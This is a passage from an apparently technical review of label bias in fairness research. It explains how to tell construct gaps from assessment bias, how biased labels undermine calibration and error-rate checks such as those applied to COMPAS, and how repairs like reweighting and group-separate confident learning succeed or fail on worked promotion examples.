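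| Admissions scores | Success in the program | Officers' opinion of the application | Admissions officers | Researchers added a bias against women | Known from the start |

In every case except the admissions scores, researchers found the error by comparing the label with something outside it. Only the blood samples were beyond dispute. Most of the other comparisons were between two imperfect measures, so each requires a reason to trust the outside measure more than the label.

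You can't reliably tell which error a label has from whether a person or a machine produced it. Claims systems and tills kept accurate records, but those records still understated what Black patients needed and what minority cashiers could do. At the sales firms, managers chose whom to promote, but the error researchers found was a construct gap.

The cases also differ in how much the researchers controlled. The tweet, résumé and interview studies were experiments, and the cashiers' schedules created something close to one. The pay and promotion studies had to rely on statistical adjustment, which leaves more room for other explanations.

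### Five designs and how each can fail

When a label is meant to forecast something, researchers can check it against what happened later. They found both the sales firms' construct gap and the retail chain's biased ratings of potential this way. The follow-up showed only a mismatch, and researchers needed to know how each label was produced to identify the error. The sales figures behind the promotions were accurate, so the error was in using them to choose managers. The ratings of potential were meant to forecast performance, so when women outperformed men with the same ratings, the supervisors' judgment was more likely at fault.

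Following people up works only if the later outcome is fair, exists for everyone in the comparison, and doesn't depend on the decision under study. At the retail chain, supervisors also produced the later ratings. At the sales firms, nobody could observe how the unpromoted workers would have performed as managers. A promotion can also change the outcome, for example if the company trains its new managers. The method can also miss prejudice altogether, as it did in the invented sales company, where half of the promoted men and half of the promoted women managed well.

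Having different raters judge the same person can expose assessment bias, because real differences between people don't affect the comparison. But the design can't detect prejudice the raters share, and it fails if employees work differently for different supervisors. It also can't detect a construct gap, since two supervisors can agree perfectly about sales when the employer wants to know about managing. The oximeter studies likewise compared two measurements of the same person, with the advantage that doctors already knew which one to believe.

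Comparing several proxies for one target is better suited to finding construct gaps than label bias. Claims data and medical records described the same patients and were both reasonably accurate, so their disagreement must have come mainly from differences in what they recorded. Disagreement between ratings and output counts is harder to interpret, because the ratings could be prejudiced or the counts could leave out parts of the job. Agreement between them is weak evidence that either is fair, because prejudice can lower both.

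Audit studies hold quality fixed and vary the group. In the résumé data that Sariola and colleagues used, callbacks were 18% less common for applicants of about 50 than for those of about 30, and 35% less common for those of about 65. Employers saw comparable résumés, so this is the most direct evidence of assessment bias in any of the hiring cases. It is not evidence about the construct gap, because an employer who chose applicants by the typeface of their résumés would still pass the audit by treating all ages equally.

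Equal quality is also hard to arrange when the characteristic is age. A 65-year-old with the ten-year work history of a 30-year-old seems to have something to hide, while one with a 40-year history no longer matches the younger applicant. The cashier study avoided this problem by comparing the same worker under different managers. But it measured how managers' prejudice changed the workers' performance, whereas an audit study measures how prejudice changes employers' judgment of applicants.

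The last design is to observe the intermediate record, C in the formula used for the sales companies. This comes closest to separating the two errors directly, and at those companies it distinguished unfair promotions from unequal accounts. At the retail chain, the intermediate record was the performance and potential ratings, which researchers used to trace about half of the promotion gap to the ratings of potential.

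The design assumes that the record contains everything the managers were supposed to consider. If the policy also rewards coaching and the file contains only sales, unequal promotions among people with equal sales might be fair. An intermediate record can also reflect prejudice from an earlier step, as the sales figures did at the company that gave men the big accounts. Researchers can address this by looking one step further back, at who assigned the accounts, but the record of those assignments may have the same problem.

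### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram shows which things affect which others by drawing arrows from causes to effects. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use one to sort the errors that can separate a target from its proxy. Their diagram contains a person's recorded features, information that only the human decision-maker sees, the decision, the target and the proxy. They identify five sources of error, given here with examples from employment:

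- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between proxy and target, such as a rating that understates someone's performance.
- Intervention effects occur when the decision changes the outcome, as when a new manager improves because of training that came with the promotion.
- Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for some people, such as those hired.
- Selection bias arises because the features that guided past decisions made the people with outcomes unrepresentative of all applicants.
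- Confounding occurs when something missing from the data, such as the impression a person made at interview, affected both the decision and the outcome.

If the decision can't affect the target, only outcome measurement error remains. A tweet stays the same whatever an annotator thinks of it, whereas a hiring decision determines whether there will be any job performance to measure. This is largely why the tweet labels were easier to study than the employment labels.

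Guerdan and colleagues put the construct gap and assessment bias together under outcome measurement error, so their diagram doesn't separate the two. One can separate them by inserting the recorded construct between target and label:

T → C → L

An arrow from group membership to C represents a construct gap that differs between groups. An arrow from group membership to L represents assessment bias or a recording error that depends on group. The first two sales companies differ only in which of these arrows is present.

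The framework also divides model-building into two steps. A measurement model first estimates the target from whatever is on file:

estimated target = F(features, past decisions, proxy labels)

A prediction model then learns to predict that estimate from the features alone. Held-out data can test this second step but not the first, because no dataset contains the true target. Using promotions as the label means choosing an F that ignores everything except the promotion. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of predictions, and found that 66 did not distinguish the proxy from the target.

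Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, use such diagrams to work out when a second proxy can expose unfairness in a score. This depends on whether the proxy is an effect of the target or a cause of it. A performance rating is an effect of performance, and is unbiased, in their sense, if group membership makes no difference to the ratings of people who perform equally well. Completing a training course may improve performance, and is unbiased if group membership makes no difference to the performance of people with equal training.

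Suppose that men and women with the same score get different results on an unbiased proxy. If the proxy is an effect of the target, and the features influence the proxy only through the target, then men and women with that score must also differ on the target. Equal results on the proxy wouldn't show that they are equal on the target, because the proxy may be too noisy to reveal a difference. If the proxy is instead a cause of the target, equal results on the proxy imply equal results on the target, but unequal results don't show whether the target differs.

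The chronic-condition counts in the health case are an effect of health. If they are unbiased, the higher counts among Black patients with the same risk score show that the score was unfair with respect to health, although equal counts would not have shown that it was fair. A 2023 workshop abstract, also called *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias*, had already used synthetic health insurance data to show that testing only against a biased proxy can hide unfairness on the true label.

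### Several proxies for one hidden quality

Instead of choosing the best proxy, a researcher can treat several as imperfect signs of one hidden quality, or latent variable. Kraus and Kern, in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, write the relation for group g as

y = τ_g + λ_g η + ε

where y is a proxy, η is the hidden quality and ε is error. The intercept τ is the proxy's starting level, and the loading λ measures how strongly the proxy responds to the quality. Measurement invariance means that τ and λ are the same in every group. If supervisors take 0.2 points off every woman's rating, τ is lower for women. If ratings follow actual performance more closely for one group than for another, λ differs.

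Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, applied such a model to the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They used eight signs of health, including costs, the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood tests. Letting the intercept for costs differ between Black and white patients made the model fit significantly better. At the same level of estimated health, white patients' care cost 21.9% more than Black patients' (95% confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%). This difference is an estimate of the construct gap in costs that doesn't assume any single measure of health is the right one.

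Boeschoten and colleagues repeated the procedure for the other seven measures. All eight differed by race at equal estimated health, with confidence intervals that excluded zero, although the differences for avoidable costs and a kidney test were small. Each test assumes that the other measures are invariant, but according to these results, none of them was. The number of chronic conditions, which had revealed the bias in costs, showed one of the strongest differences. The paper's text and the caption of its results table imply opposite directions for these differences, so it isn't clear whether the count overstates or understates Black patients' illness.

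The trouble is more general than this data set. For each proxy k, the average difference between two groups is

difference in proxy k = difference in intercept k + λ_k × (difference in hidden quality)

Even if the loadings are known and equal in both groups, eight proxies give eight observed differences but leave nine unknowns (eight intercept differences and the true difference). A ninth proxy adds one equation and one more unknown. Estimating the true difference therefore requires a further assumption, such as that at least one proxy is unbiased.

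Suppose men outscore women by 0.5 points on ratings of potential, by 0.5 on interview scores and by 0.2 on sales, and that all three respond equally to ability. The true difference could be 0.5, with sales biased in favour of women, or 0.2, with the ratings and interview scores biased against them. It could also be zero, with all three proxies biased against women. A researcher who trusts the two proxies that agree will choose 0.5, but interviewers and supervisors at one company could easily share a prejudice.

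Kraus and Kern compared two models. The common model uses the same intercepts and loadings for everyone, so it treats differences between groups as real. The other fits them separately for each group, which puts each group on its own scale and removes the average difference. In simulations, the common model produced fairer and more accurate predictions. However, the simulated groups really did differ in the hidden quality, and the proxies measured it the same way in both groups, so the common model was correct by construction. If the simulation had included supervisors who underrated women, the common model would have treated that error as a real difference in ability.

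On the hospital data, the common model's predictions meant the same for Black and white patients on three of six health measures, but not on blood sugar, blood pressure or anaemia. Replacing the common scale for past costs with a separate one for each group made almost no difference to accuracy. Kraus and Kern advise against choosing between the models on statistical fit alone.

Latent class analysis, one of the tools that Guerdan and colleagues list, can estimate the error rates of several yes-or-no labels without knowing who truly has the quality being measured. Three labels can form eight patterns, such as yes-yes-no. The patterns' shares must add up to 100%, so the data give seven independent numbers. That matches the number of unknowns, which are the share of people with the quality and two error rates for each label. An employer could in principle do this calculation separately for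 men and women and compare the error rates.

The calculation requires the labels' errors to be unrelated among people with the same true status. Three managers who all underrate quiet women would violate this, because they wrongly reject the same women. The analysis would then count most of these women as lacking the quality. The related Hui–Walter method needs only two labels if there are two populations with different shares of qualified people, but it assumes that each label has the same error rates in both. Men and women can't serve as the two populations, since that would assume that the label bias under investigation doesn't exist.

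### Whether a model predicts something it shouldn't

Another approach is to examine the model trained on the labels. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure not capture something it isn't meant to measure. For example, a model for admitting students should predict success better than it predicts race.

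The procedure first converts the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. It then calculates a loss for each person, which is larger the less probability the model gave to what was true of that person. With one intended outcome, the test uses

Δ = loss on the forbidden outcome − loss on the intended outcome

The test assumes that Δ is zero or less on average. If the test rejects this assumption, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small. When there are several intended outcomes, the procedure instead ranks the losses for each person.

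Coston tried this on a model that used law school applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The intended outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people, compared with the 25% expected if race and the three intended outcomes were equally predictable. A version trained to hide race didn't pass either.

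The 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. After conversion, a score that contains no information would give everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. With the loss that Coston used for this comparison, −ln(probability), a white person's loss would be 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades. Race would therefore look better predicted than first-year grades for 93% of people. A measure that doesn't depend on the groups' sizes gives firmer support for Coston's concern. The model ranked a random white applicant above a random non-white one 89% of the time, but ranked a student with above-median first-year grades above one with lower grades only 63% of the time.

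With promotions, the same weakness could let a bad model pass. Suppose 12% of employees are promoted each year, half are women, and a score carries no information about promotion but predicts a person's sex correctly 80% of the time. The average loss is lower for promotion (about 0.37) than for sex (about 0.50), so the score passes the test.

Even a version of the test without this problem would not separate the two errors. A promotion model may reveal sex because supervisors were prejudiced, because the accounts were unequal, or because men and women really differ in something relevant. Coston also points out that a model can pass the test with a poor intended outcome, such as rearrest as a stand-in for crime. The test is best used as a warning that a label needs investigating.

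### Dividing up annotators' disagreement

When people produce the labels, researchers can also study how those people disagree. Chew and colleagues split the error in a judgment into parts for the case, the judge and the occasion, and they add a fourth part, δ, for tasks in which two people can reasonably hold different views:

what judge i considers true of case j = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the shared answer and δ_ij is how far the judge consistently departs from it. For offensive tweets, δ would capture the difference between two workers who consistently use different thresholds for what counts as offensive.

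For each of 500 pairs of sentences, four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators evaluated everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The table shows how much the chance of an error varied, as standard deviations on the log-odds scale.

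| What counts as an error | Variation between cases | Variation between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Departing from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Later rejecting one's own answer | 0.05 | 1.19 |

The errors came mostly from difficult cases when measured against the consensus, but almost entirely from differences between annotators when measured against each annotator's own later view. Both comparisons used the same sentences and the same annotators, and differed only in how they defined the truth.

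Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's answers more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign of real differences in interpretation, but they acknowledge that two people may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences. Four annotators are very few for estimating how much annotators vary in general.

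The experiment did not look for bias against a group, but the method can be adapted. For ratings of employees, one could write

rating = μ_j + ρ_i + γ_i G_j + σ_ij

where μ_j is employee j's performance, ρ_i is manager i's general generosity, G_j is 1 for women and 0 for men, and γ_i is the manager's extra generosity or harshness towards women. If several managers rate the same people, the data reveal which of them are harsher on women than others. They don't reveal the average harshness. Lower every γ_i by 0.2, raise every woman's μ_j by 0.2, and all the ratings stay exactly the same.

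### What no analysis of the labels can settle

Adding ratings from more managers would not solve this problem, just as adding more proxies didn't help with the hidden quality. A prejudice shared by all the raters, or a disadvantage that affects all the proxies, looks the same in the data as a real difference between the groups. Researchers can tell them apart only by adding something from outside those ratings or proxies, such as a blood sample, a résumé whose contents they control, or a defensible assumption that one measure is fair.

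The target also has to come from outside. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and co-authors in which people imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. Little would if the label were blood oxygen measured from an arterial sample, but promotions would leave many worries. Imagining that perfectly fair managers had made every promotion under the company's existing policy helps to sort them. Worries that disappear were about assessment bias, and the rest are about the construct gap or inequality that existed before the managers decided. An employer can sort them this way only after deciding what a promotion is for.

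Some assumption is unavoidable, so it helps to ask how wrong it would have to be to overturn the result. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis, and two of the cases allow a rough version. If supervisors overrated women's later performance by just 0.033 points relative to men's, that alone would explain the retail chain's whole result, so the separate sales figures are especially important there. The hospital's disparity at the programme's cut-off could be explained away only if doctors recorded one more condition for the average Black patient than for an equally sick white patient, even though Black patients saw doctors less often.

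## What biased labels do to models and fairness checks, and which repairs fit

Suppose the sales company with unfair managers trains a model that reproduces its promotions perfectly. An auditor who takes the promotions as correct will find a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both men and women, so the model passes any check that compares error rates. But it picks only 49% of the women who would manage well, compared with 70% of the men who would.

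Calibration checks ask whether a score means the same thing in each group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) defines a group-calibrated score by the condition

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

where Y is the outcome, S the score and A the group. Of the men with a score of 30%, 30% should turn out positive, and likewise for the women. The copied promotions pass this check too if Y is promotion. If Y is managerial ability, the same score means different things for men and women, because 22% of the women the model rejects would manage well and only 16% of the men.

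Demographic parity compares the share of each group that a model selects, so it doesn't use labels. Like the earlier comparison of promotion rates, it points to a possible problem here but doesn't show whether the gap between groups is fair.

### How few errors it takes to overturn a check

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) shows how large the errors in a label must be to change the result of a fairness check. Its main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Its defenders replied that COMPAS was calibrated, and several researchers then proved that a tool generally can't both be calibrated and have equal error rates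 across groups when the groups have different rates of rearrest. Both sides were checking predictions of rearrest, although a court wants to know about reoffending.

The difference between the two is the people who reoffend without being caught. To keep the math simple, Fogliato and colleagues assume that no arrests are false and that only the white group contains these hidden reoffenders. They call these assumptions implausible, but the hidden group can also represent the extra undetected crime among white people compared with Black people.

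In a hypothetical group of 1,000 white defendants, police rearrest 400. The tool rates 200 of those 400 as high risk, along with 150 of the other 600. Suppose 50 of the 600 reoffended without being caught.

| How the tool rated the 50 hidden reoffenders | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of high-risk people who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is hidden | 25% | 50% | 57% |
| All high risk | 18% | 44% | 71% |
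| Half high risk, half low | 23% | 50% | 64% |
| All low risk | 27% | 56% | 57% |

If 57% of high-risk Black defendants are also rearrested, the tool seems equally reliable for both groups. But with errors in only 5% of the labels, the share of high-risk defendants who actually reoffend could differ between the groups by up to 14 percentage points.

In the COMPAS data, Fogliato and colleagues found that the tool could fail a standard calibration test if hidden reoffenders made up 4% of white defendants, depending on their scores. At 7%, it seemed to fail whatever their scores were. Another test compares rearrest rates at each of the ten score levels. The tool failed that test with 20 hidden reoffenders if all of them were at level 8, and with 30 when the researchers ruled out such extreme concentration.

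Label errors can also make a calibrated tool look miscalibrated. The researchers built a similar tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records. It seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders, but it would have been calibrated if 6.9% of the white people who reoffended had escaped arrest.

Whether gaps of this size are realistic depends on the crime. The paper cites surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor. The bounds are worst cases, and some are too wide to be informative. In random pairs of white defendants where only one was rearrested, COMPAS ranked that one higher about 69% of the time. With 12% hidden reoffenders, the true figure for reoffending could be between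 51% and 84%.

### Worst cases on benchmark data

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of analysis to 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. They judged that 69% of the datasets had a proxy label problem, 85% had selection bias, and 85% had outcomes that depended on another of the decision-maker's policies. For example, a bank's interest rates affect who repays a loan.

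The researchers trained models to satisfy various fairness checks, then calculated how unfair the models could be, at most, if a small share of the labels were wrong. On average across the datasets, small amounts of error allowed large violations. For one model trained on the Adult data, the difference in error rates between groups could be as large as mathematically possible if up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing from the data.

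These are again worst cases. The study shows how little a passed check guarantees, but it doesn't report how many of the checks would give a different result with correct labels.

Wrong labels affected some fairness checks much more than others. Demographic parity was the most robust because it doesn't use labels. Predictive parity checks, which measure how often the model's positive or negative predictions are correct in each group, were the most fragile.

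Fawkes and colleagues proved that a model's false negative rate measured on biased labels equals its true false negative rate under two conditions. The label must have no false positives, and among people in the same group who have the target quality, the label's errors must be unrelated to the model's predictions. The result holds however many positives the label misses. The invented defendants illustrate this in the row where the hidden reoffenders split half and half, as the rearrested people did. An employer could use this result if its managers overlooked good women at random, but not if they mostly overlooked women with unusual career histories, whom a model would probably also score low.

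An assumption of this kind narrows the bounds but makes them misleading if it is false. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise starting the analysis with few assumptions. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends that anyone who reports a model's performance by group also state what they assume about the source of the bias.

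### Equal calibration on biased labels

Besides checking a model, a developer might train it to be equally calibrated for every group. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025) proved in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* that enforcing equal calibration on biased labels necessarily makes the model's calibration differ between groups on the true labels.

A short calculation shows why. Let q be the share of people with a given score who have a positive label, and let t and f be the label's true and false positive rates in their group. If the label's errors are otherwise unrelated to the score, the share who have the target quality is

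(q − f) ÷ (t − f)

At the sales company, t is 70% and f is 30% for men, while t is 49% and f is 21% for women. Equal calibration requires that men and women with the same score be promoted at the same rate. At a score where that rate is 35%, 12.5% of the men would manage well (0.05 ÷ 0.40), compared with 50% of the women (0.14 ÷ 0.28). An employer who treats these men and women alike is making a serious mistake, even though the score is perfectly calibrated on promotions.

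Zhang and colleagues also propose a partial remedy. During training, they add a penalty that limits how far calibration on the true labels can differ between groups. The penalty is based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another when a third is already known. On eight datasets of tables, images and text, the method reduced the difference in calibration by up to 7.2% without a significant loss of accuracy. Even in the best case, most of the difference evidently remained.

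### When removing a feature improves the model

Label bias also affects which features a model should use. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that removing a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike in the other features, the feature correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. This version of their theorem assumes that the prediction is linear in the feature.

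Their example is a model that uses past arrests and neighbourhood to predict future arrests, when the real aim is to predict crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed area. Each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest, so this person has probably committed fewer crimes and will probably commit fewer in future. But the same policing makes a future arrest more likely. A model that uses neighbourhood therefore correctly predicts more arrests for this person, and anyone who reads the prediction as a forecast of crime will be misled.

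The researchers simulated this with two equations:

behaviour = β × policing + personal tendency
arrests = α × policing + γ × behaviour + chance

They set α and γ to 0.4, made personal tendencies persist over time, and varied β, the link between neighbourhood and behaviour. If β is zero, the formulas in the preprint by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imply that, among people with equal past arrests, policing has a covariance of +0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future behaviour. The signs are opposite, so the model should leave out the neighbourhood. The table gives the resulting mean squared errors. Guessing the average for everyone would give an error of 1.00.

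| Model's inputs | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

With the neighbourhood included, the model is better at its official task and worse than useless at the real one.

Removing a feature helps if its covariances with the true outcome and the proxy have opposite signs, but it can also help when the signs match. By the same formulas, removal helps whenever the feature's covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the proxy. In this simulation, the signs are opposite only while β is below about 0.09, but removing the neighbourhood helps until β reaches about 0.38.

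The researchers also used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one American county. Nobody knows which of them went on to commit crimes, so the researchers simulated this under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, and did harm if they were sufficiently more likely to. The county's records can't show which is the case.

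The health data provide a better test because they include later illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 features and one with only 128, after removing past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. This improvement required no change to the label, but the data were a synthetic version of the hospital's records.

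The sales company with unequal accounts has the same problem as the police example. Of two people with equal past sales, the one with smaller accounts is probably the better seller, but the one with bigger accounts will probably sell more next year and get promoted. If the company wants a model to identify selling ability, adding account size as an input will probably make the model worse.

### Modelling the error instead

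Removing account size avoids one mistake but discards useful information, since a company that knows how much a big account adds to sales could subtract that amount. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, recommend this kind of correction as an alternative to dropping features. Their model treats the true outcome as a hidden variable and includes equations for how the proxy arises from it. Adding back the penalty in women's potential ratings, as in the promotion example, is a very simple version of this correction.

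In the simulated arrest example, their model predicted behaviour better than either of the original models at every value of β, and almost as well as a model trained on the true behaviour. Its errors were also unrelated to neighbourhood. But it had the advantage of prior estimates of β and γ that the researchers had centred on the true values.

It needs that help because arrest records determine only the sum α + βγ. If this sum is 0.4, neighbourhood might affect arrests entirely through policing (α = 0.4, β = 0) or partly through behaviour (α = 0.24, β = 0.4, γ = 0.4), and the records would look the same. When Mikhaeil and colleagues used wrong values, the predictions got worse, and a wrong β brought back the neighbourhood-related errors. They conclude that predicting crime from arrests always depends on prior assumptions about crime.

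Their second example had better outside information. Earlier research estimated that among Americans with diabetes, 16% of those with health insurance and 29% of those without it are undiagnosed. The researchers trained models on diagnoses from a national health survey and checked them against blood tests. Ordinary models underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status made the underestimate worse for uninsured people. The measurement model, which used the 16% and 29% figures, gave estimates close to the true risk for both groups. Its accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 85.8% for the ordinary models, so accuracy alone would barely show the improvement.

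This repair can handle a construct gap, measurement bias or assessment bias, as long as someone knows the size of the error. Employers rarely have anything like the diabetes figures. Mikhaeil and colleagues point out that a correction using a protected characteristic may also be illegal.

### Better labels and fairer raters

The most direct repair for a construct gap is to train on a different label, as when measures of illness replaced health costs. The employer first has to decide what it wants to predict, then look for recorded data that measure it more closely. For managerial ability, subordinates' sales are a closer measure than the manager's own sales before promotion, but data on subordinates' sales exist only for people who became managers.

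If the better label is expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample. Even a sample too small to train a model can show which features, and which of several existing models, best predict the real target.

Relabelling by fairer raters assumes that the problem is assessment bias, that the evidence the raters see is fair, and that they are answering the right question.

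### Reweighting the labels

When nobody can produce new labels, an analyst can change how much the existing ones count. Jiang and Nachum's method is for labels that a biased labeler has distorted, and it assumes that the labeler changed them no more than the bias required. The analyst must also know a fairness condition that the undistorted labels satisfied, such as equal shares of positive labels for men and women. The method then repeats four steps:

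1. Train a model on the labels.
2. Measure how far its predictions are from the fairness condition.
3. Give more weight to positive labels, and less to negative ones, in the group that the model selects too rarely, and do the opposite in the other group.
4. Train the model again with the new weights, until it meets the condition.

At the sales company with unfair managers, women's weighted promotion rate would equal men's 42% if each promoted woman counted 1.74 times as much as each woman the managers passed over. Without these weights, a model that uses sex and sales records would give women with strong records a 70% chance of promotion. The weights raise that to 80%, but fair managers would have promoted all of these women. The repair is incomplete because the managers' prejudice doesn't quite have the mathematical form that the method assumes.

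The same weights change nothing at the company with unequal accounts. It promoted every woman with a strong record and no woman without one, so there are no conflicting cases for the weights to rebalance. The model still predicts a 100% chance of promotion for women with strong records and 0% for other women.

Li and colleagues object that the weights depend only on group and recorded label, so they can't show which labels are wrong or improve the data for any other use. They also criticise two alternatives. Wang and co-authors' method requires the label's error rates in each group, which people rarely know. A 2009 method by Kamiran and Calders changes as few labels as possible to make the groups' rates equal. Equalising the rates is a mistake if the true rates differ.

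### Looking for wrong labels in each group separately

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, introduced a method that tries to find the individual wrong labels. It builds on confident learning, which flags a label when a model confidently predicts the opposite. Their version works on each group separately:

1. Train a model on that group alone, and predict each person's chance of a positive label from a model that has not seen that person's own label.
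2. Average these predictions among people with positive labels to get an upper threshold, and among people with negative labels to get a lower one.
3. Flag anyone with a negative label whose prediction is at or above the upper threshold, and anyone with a positive label whose prediction is at or below the lower one.

The 2023 version deletes the flagged cases, while the 2025 version sends them to people for review, which is safer because flags can be wrong.

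At the company with unfair managers, a model trained on women's sales records would predict a 70% chance of promotion for those with strong records and zero for the rest, so the upper threshold is 70% and the lower one 12.5%. The method flags only the 126 women with strong records whom the managers passed over. With real data, the predictions would scatter around 70%, and the method would miss some of these women.

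Separating the groups matters here. A single model with sex as an input would predict 100% for men with strong records and 70% for women with strong records. The shared upper threshold would be about 88%, so it would flag no women.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated cases. In the smaller group, 40% of the true positives were labelled negative, and in the larger group, 20% of the true negatives were labelled positive. The method found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning, and a larger share of its flags were correct. The simulation favoured separate models for each group, because the link between the features and the true label was almost entirely different in the two groups. The 2025 paper also tested the method on hate speech labels, using higher-quality labels as the reference, and it again found more errors without doing worse for any group.

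The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. If managers pass over mothers in particular and the data record who has children, the model will learn that mothers don't get promoted, and the method won't flag their wrong labels. The method also needs features that predict the label well. If they barely do, everyone's predictions will cluster around the same value, both thresholds will fall in the middle of the cluster, and the method could flag nearly half of all labels. The models of employers' callbacks did little better than guessing, so they would be a poor basis for it.

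### Training for the worst case

Liou (2026), in *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a poster at an event for women in machine learning during the ICML conference, doesn't try to identify wrong labels. The work assumes that people's true labels come from an ideal, unbiased distribution and that noise which depends on their group has corrupted them. Since nobody knows exactly how much noise there was, the method is minimax, meaning that it prepares for the worst case. In practice, it minimises

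corrected risk = risk on the recorded labels − a correction

where risk is the average penalty for wrong predictions. The correction has an exact formula, so the method needs only the biased data.

On partly artificial datasets, this improved both accuracy and fairness on the unbiased labels. Many papers report that fairness reduces accuracy, but *Fair Learning with Biased Labels* argues that part of the apparent loss comes from measuring accuracy on biased labels. The experiments support this argument where the assumed kind of corruption exists, but they can't show that a real employer's labels have it. The poster rightly calls this assumption a "worldview".

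### Whether to assume that the groups are equal

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian distinguish people's real qualities (the construct space) from the recorded data (the observed space). They describe two assumptions about how these relate. Under "what you see is what you get", the data show the qualities roughly as they are. Under "we're all equal", groups have the same qualities on average, so any difference between them in the data is a distortion. They argue that a procedure that is fair under one assumption can be unfair under the other.

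People who assume equality can point out that trusting the data is an assumption too, and often a worse one. It assumes that the label bias is exactly zero, which was false in nearly every case researchers could check. Trusting biased data can also make the bias last longer. If a company promotes few women because its records show few good women managers, next year's records will include few women managers as well. If the equality assumption is right, fairness constraints can also make a model more accurate, a possibility that *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) investigates.

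One objection to assuming equal rates is that groups often do differ. Li and colleagues point out that some diseases are more common in some populations and that hate speech targets some groups more than others. Someone who assumed equal rates of diabetes would declare healthy people ill in one group or miss sick people in the other. Real differences can also result from injustice. If women have gained less experience because they were given small accounts, labels that assume equal ability would hide that harm, and the company might promote people it should first have trained.

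Equality between groups is especially doubtful among people who have already been selected. If the French supermarket chain did hire only the stronger minority applicants, assuming equality would have meant underrating its minority cashiers.

Fogliato and colleagues' analysis also covers the cases between these two assumptions by varying the share of white defendants who reoffend without being rearrested. The rearrest data are right if that share is 0%, and white and Black defendants reoffend at the same rate if it is 12%. COMPAS could fail the calibration test at 4% and seemed certain to fail at 7%. Someone can therefore reject the assumption of equal rates and still have good reason to doubt that COMPAS is calibrated.

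When Fogliato and colleagues assumed that groups reoffend at equal rates, the differences in COMPAS's error rates grew in most scenarios. This counts against some people's hope that the differences were merely a result of unequal rearrest rates.

An analyst should therefore assume equality only where there is a specific reason to, as there was in the age discrimination study, which used comparable résumés. An employer can't be sure that ordinary applicants are comparable, and would do better to report results for several assumptions between the two extremes.

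### What happens when a repair meets the wrong error

The two sales companies have identical promotion tables, so repairs are easy to compare. The table shows how often women would have positive labels after each repair, first among those who would manage well and then among those who wouldn't. For men, the figures are 70% and 30% throughout. The last row assumes that women would sell as well as men with equal accounts, and that the company can adjust for accounts exactly.

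| Repair | Unfair managers | Unequal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% and 21% | 49% and 21% |
| Fair managers decide again from the same sales records | 70% and 30% | 49% and 21% |
| Flag labels separately by sex, then correct them | 70% and 30% | 49% and 21% |
| Use sales records as the label | 70% and 30% | 49% and 21% |
| Relabel 126 women at random as promoted | 58% and 35% | 58% and 35% |
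| Use sales adjusted for accounts as the label | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% |

Three of the repairs work perfectly at the company with unfair managers and do nothing at the other company. Fair managers who promote people with strong records will make the same decisions there as before, because the managers there were already fair. Flagging finds no suspicious labels there, since every promotion matches the sales records.

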